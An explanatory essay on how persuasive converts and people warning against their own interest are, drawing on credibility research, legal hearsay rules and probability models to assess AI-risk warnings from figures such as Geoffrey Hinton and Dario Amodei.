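# How persuasive are converts and people who warn against their own interest? Research findings and the case of AI risk

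## The speakers, the question and the terms

Source credibility is how believable an audience finds a speaker. Psychologists have studied it by experiment since the middle of the twentieth century, and much of their work draws on the idea that people trust a speaker more if he reverses a known position or says something that seems to hurt his own interests. Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are an obvious test case for this idea, because some of the best-known people who give them either built the field or run companies in it.

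Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 for his work on machine learning and neural networks, the programs that learn from examples and underlie today's AI systems. In November 2026 he told the Guardian that humanity might have been better off without the technology. Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, also reported that he forecast a large-scale incident within a year or so, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops and sells AI models. He has warned that malicious people could use AI to make biological weapons and that a superintelligent system could wipe out humanity. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, found such admissions even more astonishing because they came from a young firm that has yet to turn a net profit and has committed $1 trillion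 to infrastructure.

Why should anyone believe a warning from Hinton or Amodei more than the same warning from a campaigner who has opposed AI from the start? The usual answer is that the campaigner would object whether or not the danger was real, so his objection is weak evidence of danger, while Hinton and Amodei had strong reasons to keep quiet. That answer assumes that listeners know the speaker's past or interests, interpret them correctly, and care about them. Whether a warning is believed is also separate from whether it is true, since an audience can have sensible reasons to believe a false warning and can ignore a true one.

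### Expertise, trustworthiness and surprise

Credibility consists of expertise, the audience's belief that the speaker knows the truth, and trustworthiness, its belief that he will tell it. The textbook chapter *Credibility* illustrates the difference with a car mechanic, who may be honest but incompetent, or skilled but inclined to overcharge. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, varied expertise and trustworthiness separately. Participants estimated a used car's value from its published guide price, from the estimate of someone who had examined it, or from both. The examiners differed in mechanical skill, and each was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller, or neutral.

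If the seller admitted that the car was worth little, he would be giving reluctant testimony, which is a statement that conflicts with the speaker's apparent interest. Buyers can only guess at the seller's actual interest, so he could seem reluctant when he was really criticizing one car to sell a more expensive one.

Reluctant testimony is one form of expectancy disconfirmation, in which a speaker takes a position the audience did not expect. Researchers can check that the expectation exists before they test the effect of violating it. In *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, a master's thesis in psychology, Wood (1978) described "Jim H." to students as a fellow student with strong opinions either for or against unlimited freedom of speech. A separate group of 79 students, who never saw his later statement, rated how likely he was to take various positions on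 restricting pornography on campus. On a 15-point scale of likelihood, positions that fitted his background averaged about 12, while positions that clashed with it, such as support for restrictions from a free speech advocate, averaged about 4.

In a framework taken from her earlier work with Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken, Wood also distinguishes two suspicions an audience may have about a speaker. Knowledge bias is the suspicion that a speaker's background has distorted his view of the facts. A lifelong opponent of a technology invites this suspicion even if he is sincere. Reporting bias is the suspicion that a speaker knows the facts but has a reason not to state them, as when a company head praises his own product. On this account, Hinton has an advantage because his warning goes against his background, and Amodei has one because his warning goes against his business interests.

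A convert is a speaker who publicly held one position and now argues for an opposing one. Converts often describe how they changed their minds. In *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, Lyons, Hasell and colleagues call this a conversion message, which they define as an account of the process that led the speaker to reject one belief for a different, usually incompatible, one. A convert who doesn't give a conversion message will seem like an ordinary advocate to an audience that doesn't know his earlier position.

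### Reversal and self-interest are separate

Reversal and self-sacrifice often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Converts may lose friends, income and reputation, or they may lose nothing. Lyons and colleagues note that conversion stories in politics tend to describe changes of heart at an opportune moment, and a candidate who changes his position just as voters do benefits from the change. A speaker can also warn against his own interest without having changed his mind. Lyons and colleagues give the example of a politician who attacks his party's policy although he never endorsed it.

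The people who warn about AI differ on both properties. The table compares three groups with the lifelong critic. "Pioneers" are senior researchers in deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) who began to warn about AI risk in 2023, chiefly Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

| Speaker | Reversal of a public position? | Against apparent interest? |
|---|---|---|
| Lifelong critic | No | No |
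| Pioneer | In part: a career spent advancing the field, then warnings about it | In part: the warning casts doubt on the speaker's life's work, but his salary may no longer depend on the industry |
| Serving executive | Usually not | On the surface, yes: the warning could frighten customers and investors or invite regulation |
| Departing employee | Not necessarily | Yes, if leaving costs pay or prospects; less clearly once he has left |

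Several entries in the table are less certain than they look. A convert, as defined here, must have stated a position, and Hinton's life's work is a kind of endorsement of AI but not a public statement that it is safe. His present opinion is also not a complete reversal. In Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, a Romanian account of the Guardian interview, he denies being a doom-monger and says that AI could still lead to a wonderful future. According to the same account, he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Leaving a job can show an audience that the speaker has given something up, but it also removes the interest that his later warnings would have gone against.

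Amodei has had no comparable change of mind. Kennedy describes him as notorious for dire predictions, so an audience that follows the industry expects them from him, and the only surprise is that they come from someone in his position. Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI* mentions a former employee of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who wrote in September 2026 that AI had the potential to kill everyone and that time to prevent it might run out. The statement doesn't show whether he had changed his mind or had thought so throughout his employment. A resignation is evidence of a break with an employer, but readers may also take it as evidence of a change of mind.

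### Four things a warning can achieve

Calling a warning "effective" may mean that it drew attention, raised trust in the speaker, made people believe the claim, or won support for some action. A warning can do any one of these without the others.

Attention is the easiest to observe. Hinton's remarks to the Guardian appeared again in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* and in at least two Romanian outlets. This shows that editors thought the remarks worth repeating, but it isn't evidence that any reader became more worried.

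Trust and belief are harder to tell apart, but experiments show that they are less closely connected than common sense suggests. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that people at first discounted material from sources they distrusted. In time they stopped associating the content with its source and came to accept what they had doubted, though not because they trusted the source more. Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978), in *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, reported two experiments on when a highly credible speaker is more persuasive than a less credible one, when he is less persuasive, and when credibility makes no difference. They concluded that much depends on the listener's prior opinion. A finding that audiences trust converts would therefore not show that converts persuade them.

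Supporting action is a further step. Hinton wants an independent authority, similar to the American drug regulator, that would require companies to show that an AI model does more good than harm before they release it. A listener might accept everything he says about the danger and still reject the agency as slow or unworkable. Hinton responds to Anthropic in much the same way. Kennedy reports that Hinton is glad the company warns of the dangers but is not convinced by its argument for pressing on despite them in case China gets there first.

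Investors heard Amodei's predictions and bought Anthropic's shares anyway. Paul Kedrosky, an investor quoted by Kennedy, thinks many of them were nervous and saw a last chance to make money before things got worse. If he is right, believing the warning gave them a reason to buy. But this is one observer's interpretation, and nobody in Kennedy's account measured what the buyers believed. Tom's Guide presents Hinton's opinions alongside American ballot results in which 37 measures to restrict data centres passed, compared with one that allowed expansion. Voters could easily have supported those restrictions without having heard of Hinton.

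Even careful researchers combine some of these outcomes. Lyons and colleagues measured the speaker's credibility and the strength of his arguments on separate scales, but they combined participants' beliefs about the safety of genetically modified (GM) food, willingness to eat it and opinions on two policies in one measure. This can hide differences between the items, because on average participants leaned slightly against a ban on GM crops but clearly favoured mandatory labels.

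### More persuasive than whom?

If listeners in an experiment agree more with a convert than with another speaker, the meaning of the result depends almost entirely on who the other speaker was.

The convert may be compared with a speaker whom the audience already suspects. Levine and Valle (1975), in *The convert as a credible communicator*, presented a message against alcohol as the work of either a former alcoholic or a lifelong teetotaller. Participants rated the former alcoholic and his message more favourably, even when the two texts were identical. People usually have this contrast in mind when they say that converts persuade, and it bears most directly on the question of the lifelong critic. However, it cannot show whether the convert gained trust or the teetotaller lost it. It also cannot separate the effect of changing sides from the effect of having first-hand experience of drinking.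 Ratings were higher when the convert's past drinking had been extreme compared with the participant's own, but a larger reversal and deeper experience would explain this equally well.

Wood included a neutral speaker, which helps to show whether the surprising one gained anything. In her study, 288 students read Jim's statement on pornography. Some had learned that his background pointed the same way as the statement, some that it pointed the opposite way, and some nothing about his background. Jim changed opinions more when his statement went against his background than when it matched, but neither condition differed reliably from the one with no background. This result is compatible with surprise only preventing the distrust that listeners feel toward a partisan, leaving the speaker about as persuasive as a stranger. But with roughly a hundred students in each group, Wood could have missed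 a modest advantage for the surprising speaker over the neutral one.

The remaining possibility is to compare a convert with himself. Lyons and colleagues used videos of Mark Lynas, a British environmental writer who had campaigned against GM crops and later spoke in favour of them. Some of their 727 American participants saw him argue for the crops with no mention of his past, and others saw him say that he had changed his mind. Those who heard of the change rated his arguments as stronger, but did not reliably rate him as more credible. This design holds his face, voice and qualifications constant, which a comparison between two people cannot do. However, the conversion videos also included Lynas's former objections, so the scripts differed in more than the mention of his conversion. When the researchers checked, 54 per cent of the people who had seen the version without the conversion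 also said that he had changed his mind, against more than 90 per cent in the other groups, so the groups differed less in this belief than the researchers had planned.

Outside the laboratory, too, how persuasive a speaker seems depends on who he is compared with. Hinton looks far more persuasive than a career critic of AI, but some of that may come from his Nobel Prize and decades of research. According to Știrile ProTV, he told the makers of a recent documentary that his reputation makes him a spokesman and that he has to use it. He might have a much smaller advantage over an equally distinguished scientist with no history in the industry. The most informative comparison would be with a Hinton who had voiced his worries publicly since the 1980s, but nobody can observe that. Amodei's advantage would also depend on whether he was compared with an executive who promised only benefits or an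 auditor with nothing to sell.

### Four accounts of the surprising speaker

There are four competing explanations of how audiences respond, and more than one may hold for the same speaker before different listeners. The first is that people trust a surprising statement more, because when they can't explain it by the speaker's background or interest, they attribute it to the facts. The second is that the arguments themselves persuade, and a reversal helps by presenting both sides of the case and giving people cause to examine the reasons. The third is that reversal reduces trust, since someone who changes sides can look unreliable to strangers and disloyal to old allies. Discover's *Mark Lynas Responds to His Detractors*, for example, describes anti-GM campaigners as still angry, and feeling betrayed by one of their own, almost a month after the speech in which Lynas apologised for his activism.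 The fourth, which applies mainly to executives, is that the warning serves the speaker's own interest, because calling his product dangerous also advertises its power or gains him a say in the rules that will govern it.

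## The view that speaking against expectation earns trust

People who hear a claim usually also wonder why the speaker made it. If an estate agent tells a buyer that a house's roof is sound, she may be saying so because it is true or because she wants her commission. If she says the roof will need replacing within two years, her commission cannot explain the remark, so the obvious remaining explanation is that the roof is in poor condition. The buyer can conclude this without knowing anything about roofs or her character. Similarly, a newspaper reader who cannot assess neural networks and has never met Hinton or Amodei still has a fair idea of what people in their jobs normally say.

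### Discounting and augmentation

The social psychologist Harold Kelley described this reasoning with two principles in *Attribution in social interaction* (1972). The discounting principle is that people give a possible cause less weight when they can see another plausible cause of the same event. The augmentation principle is that they give a cause more weight when the event happened despite something that should have prevented it.

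Wood applies both principles to persuasion. A speaker may take a position because of pressure from his situation, his personal characteristics, or the facts he is describing. Listeners are less likely to attribute his position to the facts if his background or audience would have led him to say the same thing anyway. If his background or audience favored the opposite position, they infer that the facts were strong enough to outweigh that influence.

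Discounting a claim is milder than disbelieving it. A home buyer can discount a real estate agent's praise of a roof without suspecting her of lying, since she would have praised a sound roof too. Her praise just barely changes his opinion of the roof. People can likewise discount a lifelong critic's warning about AI while thinking him honest and well informed.

Tests of Kelley's principles outside persuasion have had mixed results. *Augmentation, Single Causation, Discounting, and Minimum Causation in Attributions* describes the earlier research as inconsistent and reports an attempt to test the principles together by measuring how certain people were about a cause. People were significantly more certain when the event had happened despite resistance than when they knew of a single cause and no obstacle. The evidence for discounting was weaker, though the difference was in the predicted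 direction. This is mildly encouraging for the view that surprising speakers earn trust, since the principle that favours them had stronger support than the one that counts against predictable speakers.

### Statements against interest in court

Lawyers relied on the same inference long before psychologists tested it. American federal courts normally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, makes an exception for some statements by people who are unavailable to testify. The statement must be one that a reasonable person in the speaker's position would have made only if he believed it, because it was so contrary to his financial interests, so damaging to a claim of his own, or so likely to expose him to civil or criminal liability. A judge could admit a dead bookkeeper's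 remark to a friend that she had been stealing money from her employer.

Judges have had to work out when a statement really is against the speaker's interest, and the same difficulties arise outside court. In 1981 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted a warning from the committee that drafted the hearsay exception for such statements. A suspect who confesses in custody and implicates someone else appears to harm himself, but may have spoken from "a desire to curry favor with the authorities". In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court required judges to apply the exception to each remark separately. A suspect who says "I drove the car, but he planned the robbery" harms himself in the first half of the sentence and may help himself in the second.

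A listener could treat an executive's speech in the same way. If he says that his industry's products could kill people and that his own company is the most likely to build them safely, only the first claim runs against his apparent interest, and it gives the listener no reason to believe the second.

In criminal cases, the rule also requires corroborating circumstances, and since December 2024 federal judges must consider any evidence that supports or undermines the statement, according to the North Dakota Courts' note on their own version of the rule. The exception lets a jury hear the statement but doesn't settle whether it is true. Its long use also doesn't show that ordinary audiences reason this way, so researchers had to test that by varying the speaker and measuring what people believed.

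### A criminal who wanted stricter courts

Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), in *On increasing the persuasiveness of a low prestige communicator*, had students read a newspaper interview with either a prosecutor or a criminal, whom few people would trust. The speaker argued for either stronger or weaker courts and law enforcement. The criminal had an obvious interest in weaker enforcement, and the prosecutor in stronger enforcement, which would give his side more power.

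The criminal persuaded nobody when he asked for leniency, and the students moved slightly away from his position. When he argued for stronger law enforcement, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor who said the same thing. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human*, a textbook chapter on persuasion, uses the experiment to illustrate that audiences trust people who can separate what they say from what they stand to gain.

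The criminal may well have known more than the students about what deters criminals, but this cannot explain the result by itself, because he knew just as much when he asked for leniency. His character cannot explain it either, because it was equally bad in both interviews. A more serious possibility is that the students already preferred strict courts and would have welcomed the argument from anyone. That might explain why he did better with one position than with the other, but not why he was as persuasive as the prosecutor, who had far more prestige and also argued for strict courts.

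However, the experiment shows only that speaking against interest can help a speaker who starts with very little credibility. Hinton starts with a great deal, so he has less to gain from speaking against his interest.

### A candidate, a company and a river

Walster, Aronson and Abrahams varied whether the speaker argued for or against his own interest, but they did not separate the reasons an audience might have for doubting him. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) did so in *Causal inferences about communicators and their effect on opinion change*. As Wood describes the experiment, students read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk polluting the river permanently. The description was balanced enough to leave the students neutral.

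They then read part of a campaign speech by a lawyer who was running for mayor. The speech always took the side of the environment. What differed was the reason the students had to expect it:

- Some students learned about the lawyer's past. If he had worked with environmental interests, the speech was predictable. If he had worked with industry, it was a surprise.
- Others learned about his audience. If he was speaking to environmentalists and to businessmen who depended on tourism, he was telling them what they wanted to hear. If he was speaking to the company's workers, he was telling them something that might cost them their jobs.

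Changing the lawyer's past tested the effect of knowledge bias (a distorted view of the facts), and changing his audience tested the effect of reporting bias (a reason not to state them). In both cases, the same speech was more persuasive when it was surprising than when it was predictable.

The predictable speakers were less persuasive for different reasons. Students thought the former ally of environmentalists was sincere but might be wrong because his old loyalties shaped how he saw the issue. They thought the man who pleased his audience was insincere, because he might not believe what he was saying. Listeners can therefore discount a speaker they consider honest. An AI critic who has campaigned against technology companies for decades would probably be less persuasive for the first reason, and a politician who denounces AI before an audience of anxious workers for the second.

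Every student read a speech in favour of the environment, which limits what the design can show. A lawyer with an industrial past who argues for the environment may benefit from seeming brave or public-spirited, and a lawyer who surprised people by siding with the company might not. Wood's own thesis addressed this problem with "Jim H.", the student whose views on free speech either did or did not match his position on restricting pornography. Half of her participants read him arguing for restrictions and half read him arguing against them, and the direction made no difference to how far they changed their minds.

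### From expectation to opinion

Wood also tried to trace the steps by which a listener's expectation affects his opinion. On her account, the listener first forms an expectation from what he knows about the speaker. After hearing the message, he decides why the speaker said it. That decision affects how biased the speaker seems, which in turn affects whether the listener changes his mind.

Her participants rated how much Jim's earlier views and the factual evidence had each influenced his statement. When the statement went against his background, they attributed it more to the evidence and less to his earlier views than when it matched. They also thought him less biased. They did not think him more sincere, which fits the earlier finding about knowledge bias, since Jim had given no reason to suspect he was hiding his real opinion.

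This is close to what Kelley's principles predict, but the evidence for the central step is weaker than for the others. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken had asked students how important "facts" were in explaining the lawyer's position, and found no difference between the surprising and the predictable speaker. Wood asked about "factual evidence" instead and found a difference, which she attributes to the new wording. She may be right, but if the inference shows up only when the question is worded a certain way, probably not every listener makes it consciously.

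Wood observes that the surprise had a large effect on how people explained Jim's statement, a smaller one on how biased he seemed, and a still smaller one on their opinions. The overall difference in opinion change was only marginally significant by the usual test.

Her statistical model gives a rough idea of the loss. Among participants who read a surprising statement, the coefficient linking belief in the role of factual evidence to judging Jim unbiased was 0.24, and the one linking that judgment to opinion change was 0.40. Their product is about 0.10, so if one participant credited the evidence one standard deviation more than another (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings were spread), the model would predict only about a tenth of a standard deviation more opinion change through judging Jim unbiased.

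Even this modest figure supports the view only if participants judged Jim to be unbiased before he persuaded them, as Wood assumed. They rated Jim and reported their new opinions in the same questionnaire, after reading his statement. A participant who found his arguments convincing might then have concluded that he must be unbiased, which would produce much the same correlation. Wood also found that people recalled fewer of Jim's arguments when he surprised them. This suggests that they were relying on who he was, though experiments on message scrutiny complicate this interpretation.

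The strongest evidence for this view is the repeated finding that speakers are more persuasive when they take a position listeners don't expect. Wood lists nine earlier studies in which speakers who argued against the position their characteristics or situation suggested generally persuaded more and seemed more honest, expert and impartial. There is weaker evidence that this happens because listeners attribute the speakers' statements to the facts.

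### How far a warning should move a listener

Whatever listeners actually do, probability theory says how much a warning should affect them. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a statement is if it is true than if it is false. If a speaker would issue a warning in 80% of cases where a product is dangerous and 20% of cases where it is safe, the ratio for his warning is 80 divided by 20, or 4. The listener combines it with his prior opinion by a simple rule:

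posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a product is dangerous. His prior odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If the speaker with the ratio of 4 warns him, the odds rise to 0.25 × 4 = 1, a probability of 50%.

The table applies this rule to three speakers: a neutral observer, an insider with a reason to deny danger, and someone who gains by warning. The figures are invented. The last column gives the listener's opinion if the speaker could have warned but did not.

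| Speaker | Warns if dangerous | Warns if safe | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Probability of danger after a warning | Probability of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral observer | 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% | 6% |
| Insider with a reason to deny danger | 40% | 2% | 20 | 83% | 13% |
| Speaker who gains by warning | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |

Of 1,000 products, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. The insider warns about 80 of the dangerous ones and 16 of the safe ones, so 80 of his 96 warnings are correct, or 83%. He says nothing about the other 904 products, of which 120 are dangerous, or about 13%. His silence therefore lowers the listener's estimate of danger from 20% to about 13%, and a neutral observer's silence lowers it further. The insider's warnings deserve more trust than anyone else's in the table, but a public that waited for them would miss 120 of the 200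 dangerous products.

Reluctance alone does not produce this advantage. Suppose the insider and the neutral observer judge products equally well, each believing that 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones are dangerous. Suppose also that fear for his job keeps the insider quiet half the time, whatever his evidence. He would then warn about 40% of the dangerous products and 10% of the safe ones. The ratio is still 4 to 1, so his warning, though rarer, should count for no more than the observer's.

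His false warnings would fall from 10% to 2% only if his interest stopped mistaken warnings more often than correct ones. This could happen if he spoke only when his evidence was strong enough to outweigh what he stood to lose. Or the risk of loss might deter people who would otherwise give warnings they did not believe. Both are plausible for many insiders, but a warning can be unwelcome to the speaker's employer without either being true.

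For the same reason, a surprising statement is not always informative. An insider who enjoyed provoking his colleagues might warn about 5% of dangerous products and 5% of safe ones. Each warning would surprise people, but they should ignore it because its likelihood ratio would be 1.

The number of potential speakers matters too. If a safe product had 100 insiders, each with an independent 2% chance of warning about it, the chance that at least one would do so is about 87%. Hearing that "an insider" had warned would then be very weak evidence, raising the listener's estimate that the product is unsafe only from 20% to about 22%. A newspaper reader hears only from the insider who speaks, so he could easily give the warning far too much weight. A warning is stronger evidence when it comes from someone he could have named in advance, such as one of the few founders of a field.

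A ratio can also fall below 1, in which case a statement should move the listener against what it says. If people think that criminals complain about the courts mainly when the courts are effective, a criminal's plea for leniency is a reason to keep the courts strict. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) examines a similar case in politics. Voters sometimes think better of a candidate they already like after hearing something bad about him, which observers often take as a sign of irrationality. Cohen and colleagues look for conditions under which rational voters could respond this way, and their model distinguishes voters who trust a source from those who suspect it. A response that looks irrational may therefore reflect the voter's opinion of the source.

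### Costly signals and cheap talk

Economists study the same problem from the speaker's side. A costly signal is a statement or act that people believe because someone who did not mean it would not accept the loss that comes with it. Cheap talk brings the speaker no loss, whether it is true or false. It can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing, as when a passenger tells the driver which exit to take, but it doesn't protect the listener from being misled when their interests differ.

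Suppose a public warning would cost an executive $10 million in lost sales. An executive who doubts the danger but would enjoy publicity worth $1 million will keep quiet, while one who believes the product could kill people, and would give up $50 million to prevent it, will speak. The loss is more than the warning is worth to the first executive but less than it is worth to the second, so an audience that knows these figures can infer what an executive believes from whether he speaks.

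If the publicity is worth $20 million, both executives would speak despite losing the same $10 million in sales, and the warning would no longer distinguish them. The warning's credibility therefore depends on its cost minus whatever the speaker gains. Audiences rarely know either amount, so they must judge by appearances.

A Macmillan psychology textbook describes how advertising and public relations agencies pay writers to pose as delighted customers in online reviews, with deliberate spelling mistakes to make them look like ordinary people. These reviewers are persuasive because they seem to have no stake in the sale. Agencies can fake this cheaply, but a resignation or a cancelled product is harder to fake because other people can check that the speaker gave something up.

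This gives listeners a reason to distinguish between a loss that a speaker has already taken and one he has only risked. An employee who gives up unvested shares, which he would have received only by staying, has lost them whatever happens next. An executive who warns about his industry may or may not lose customers, and he can keep talking for as long as the warnings don't hurt sales.

### Why a biased adviser can be the best one

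If people believe insiders more when they speak against their own interests, a decision maker may have reason to choose a biased adviser over the neutral one usually recommended. Calvert, a political scientist, argued in 1985 that a rational decision maker may sometimes do better with an adviser who shares his own leaning. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy. She writes that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a proposal's harmful consequences in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot, and that this matters most to leaders who will have to answer for mistakes.

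Advice is useful only if it can change a decision. An official who favours a product might withdraw it only if he thinks the chance that it is dangerous is above 60%. His estimate would be 50% after a warning from the neutral observer in the table and 6% after silence, so he would keep the product on the market either way and gain nothing by asking. After a warning from the insider, his estimate would be 83% and he would withdraw the product. The insider warns much less often and misses most of the dangerous products, but he is the only one of the three whose advice is useful to this official.

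An official with a different threshold for withdrawing the product would need a different adviser. If he would withdraw it at a 40% chance of danger, the neutral observer's warning would be enough, and would catch twice as many dangerous products as the insider's. If he would withdraw it at 10%, the insider could not help him, because the estimate is still 13% when the insider is silent and he would withdraw the product either way. The value of a biased adviser therefore depends on how likely the listener already thinks the danger is and how sure he needs to be before he acts.

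Calvert also concluded that, under some reasonable conditions, a rational decision maker should practise selective exposure, which means choosing sources that share his leanings. This holds even if biased advice is no easier to get than neutral advice and has no value in itself. People who get their news from sympathetic outlets may therefore be acting sensibly, but in this model the advantage disappears if they explain away the rare reports that are unwelcome.

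On this view, an AI enthusiast might learn more from a warning by Hinton or an AI executive than from one by an academic with no history on either side. A reader who already favours strict controls has less to gain from such a warning, because it would not change what he wants done.

### What the view predicts for pioneers and executives

People mainly suspect a pioneer of knowledge bias. They expect someone who spent his career building neural networks to see their benefits more clearly than their dangers. If he warns about the dangers, his background cannot explain the warning, so listeners should conclude that he has seen something serious. As with the lawyer who had worked for industry, they should think him less biased than a lifelong critic, but not necessarily more sincere.

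The prediction depends on what listeners know about the speaker. An article that identifies Hinton as a founder of the field should persuade readers more than one that quotes the same words but calls him only a computer scientist. Part of the difference would come from his expertise rather than from surprise.

The advantage should also shrink with time. In 2023 a warning from Hinton was unexpected, but a reader who has since seen a dozen of them expects the next. On this view, an announcement that he had been wrong and the danger was small would now be more persuasive than another warning, because it would be more surprising. Further warnings could still move people if they contained new evidence or reached readers who had not heard of him.

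The view's implications for extreme claims, such as the claim that AI could wipe out humanity, are less clear. Wood expected that if a position was very far from listeners' own, they would not think the facts had led the speaker to it, however surprising the speaker was. In her experiment, it made no difference whether Jim took a moderate or an extreme position. But her participants considered pornography on campus only moderately important, and she suggests that they might have resisted an extreme position on an issue they cared about more. When Jim's position was surprising, they also guessed that his private opinion was milder than the one he had stated. Readers may similarly conclude that Hinton is worried, but less worried than he sounds.

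A serving executive is open to suspicion of reporting bias, because customers and investors prefer to hear that a product is safe and people expect a company head to oblige them. If he says that it is dangerous, he should seem more sincere and less biased. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's candidate gained by telling company workers what they did not want to hear, so an executive should be more convincing when he warns investors who are about to buy shares in his company than when he gives the same warning to a conference of safety researchers.

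This assumes that listeners think the warning hurts Amodei. If they do, he resembles the insider in the table, and his warning should raise a listener's estimate from 20% to 83%. If they think he gains from the attention, he resembles the speaker who profits by warning, and the same words should raise it only to 27%. Readers who know that Amodei has given such warnings for years may put the ratio lower still, since they would expect another one whether or not the latest model was dangerous. They should give his warning more weight if he said that a particular Anthropic product was too dangerous to sell and then kept it off the market, because they could see what the company had given up.

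## The view that converts persuade through their arguments

A speaker who surprises a listener may win his attention rather than his trust. Suppose a man is half listening to a radio interview when the head of an environmental charity endorses nuclear power. He turns up the volume and weighs figures on accidents and emissions that he would normally have ignored. Good figures may change his mind even if his opinion of the speaker stays the same, and he will also notice if the figures are poor.

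A convert's arguments could persuade people in two ways. Surprise at the conversion may make people examine his arguments more closely, which helps him if the arguments are strong and hurts him if they are weak. Or the story of the conversion may make his arguments look better, whatever their quality. Either way, a convert could persuade people who trust him no more than they trust anyone else.

Psychologists measure how closely people scrutinise a message by giving some of them strong arguments for a proposal and others weak ones. If those who read the strong arguments end up much more favourable than those who read the weak ones, people must have been attending to the content. If both groups end up with the same opinion, they were probably relying on something else, such as the speaker's job or reputation. This matters because, according to research that Lyons and colleagues cite, opinions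 that people form by thinking about arguments last longer and predict behaviour better.

### Three videos of Mark Lynas

Lyons and colleagues drew their evidence for this view from videos of Mark Lynas, the former campaigner against GM crops. In the plain 90-second version, he argued that GM crops reduce the use of insecticide and are worth billions of dollars to farmers in developing countries. He added that farmers in Brazil and India had been keen enough to use pirated seed, and that genetic modification is more exact than ordinary plant breeding and carries less risk.

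In a conversion video of about the same length, he contrasted these arguments with his earlier beliefs, which he now called myths. He had believed that the crops needed more chemicals, that only big companies benefited from them, that developing countries did not want them, and that the technology was dangerous. A longer conversion video, lasting three and a quarter minutes, also explained how he changed his mind. He had realised that the movement he helped to lead was hostile to science, while he was defending science on climate change, and this contradiction led him to read the research.

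Both conversion videos raised viewers' ratings of his arguments by about 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, or just over a quarter of a standard deviation. Ratings of his credibility, which included honesty and expertise, rose by 0.02 points after the short conversion video and 0.13 after the long one, but neither increase was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that conversion messages work because their arguments are strong, not because changing sides is a costly signal.

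The story of how Lynas changed his mind made almost no difference to the ratings of his arguments, with estimates of 0.276 without it and 0.277 with it. Lyons and colleagues had expected the story to help, because audiences may judge a position partly by how the speaker reached it. If their result holds more widely, a scientist who briefly contrasts his old and new views will do about as well as one who tells the whole story.

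### Whether the videos changed opinions

It is less clear that the conversion videos made viewers more favourable to GM food. Lyons and colleagues model argument strength as a mediator, a step through which the videos could affect support for GM food. Each extra point in ratings of argument strength was associated with a rise of 0.530 in support. Multiplying this figure by the rise in argument ratings gives the effect through argument strength. The total effect also includes a small effect through credibility and any effect through neither.

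| Effect on support for GM food | Short conversion video | Long conversion video |
|---|---|---|
| Through argument strength | 0.276 × 0.530 = 0.146 | 0.277 × 0.530 = 0.147 |
| Through credibility | 0.018 × 0.046 = 0.001 | 0.129 × 0.046 = 0.006 |
| Remainder | −0.063 | −0.024 |
| Total | 0.084 | 0.129 |

The standard deviation of support was 0.75, so the totals are about 0.11 and 0.17 of a standard deviation. Lyons and colleagues do not report either total or test whether it differs from zero. The standard errors in their tables imply margins of error, on the original support scale, of roughly 0.15 either way for the short video and 0.14 for the long one. Both ranges include zero, though the long video's barely does.

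The article nevertheless states that the conversion messages changed attitudes significantly more than the plain one. Lyons likewise says in *Can a Critic Who Becomes a Believer Sway Others?*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release about the research, that people who saw a conversion message had a more favourable attitude. That may well be true, but an experiment of this size could not reliably detect such a small difference. An effect through a mediator can pass a statistical test when the total effect does not, because the test depends heavily on how closely the mediator and the outcome are related.

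The two were bound to be closely related here. Participants rated each argument on six items, including whether it helped them feel confident about GM crops and whether they agreed with it. Someone who already liked GM crops would tend to say yes to both. Participants also gave their opinions of GM food before rating the arguments, so some probably rated the arguments to match. Taber and Lodge found this tendency with affirmative action and gun control in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*. Their participants judged arguments they already agreed with to be stronger, accepted them uncritically, and mentally argued against the others.

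This probably doesn't explain the whole rise in argument ratings, which was larger, in standard deviations, than the rise in support. If viewers had first become more supportive of GM food and then rated the arguments higher as a result, their support should have risen more than their ratings. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that people thought more highly of Lynas's arguments when he presented them as a change of mind, but much weaker evidence that this changed their opinion of GM food.

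### Whether credibility stayed the same

The finding that Lynas gained no credibility is also weaker than it looks, because 54 per cent of those who saw the plain video thought he had changed his mind, and the conversion videos raised that share by only about 38 percentage points. Some viewers of the plain video may have guessed this from its title card, which introduced him as the author of two books on climate change who was in favour of GM crops.

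If that belief was what affected the ratings, the experiment captured only about 38 per cent of its effect. Dividing by 0.38 would raise the 0.13-point gain in credibility after the long video to about 0.34, but it would also raise the gain in argument ratings to more than 0.7, which would still be the larger gain. The correction also assumes that nothing else in the videos affected the ratings, which is doubtful. But even without the correction, the margin of error on the credibility gain runs from about −0.09 to 0.35, and the top of that range is as large as the gain in argument ratings.

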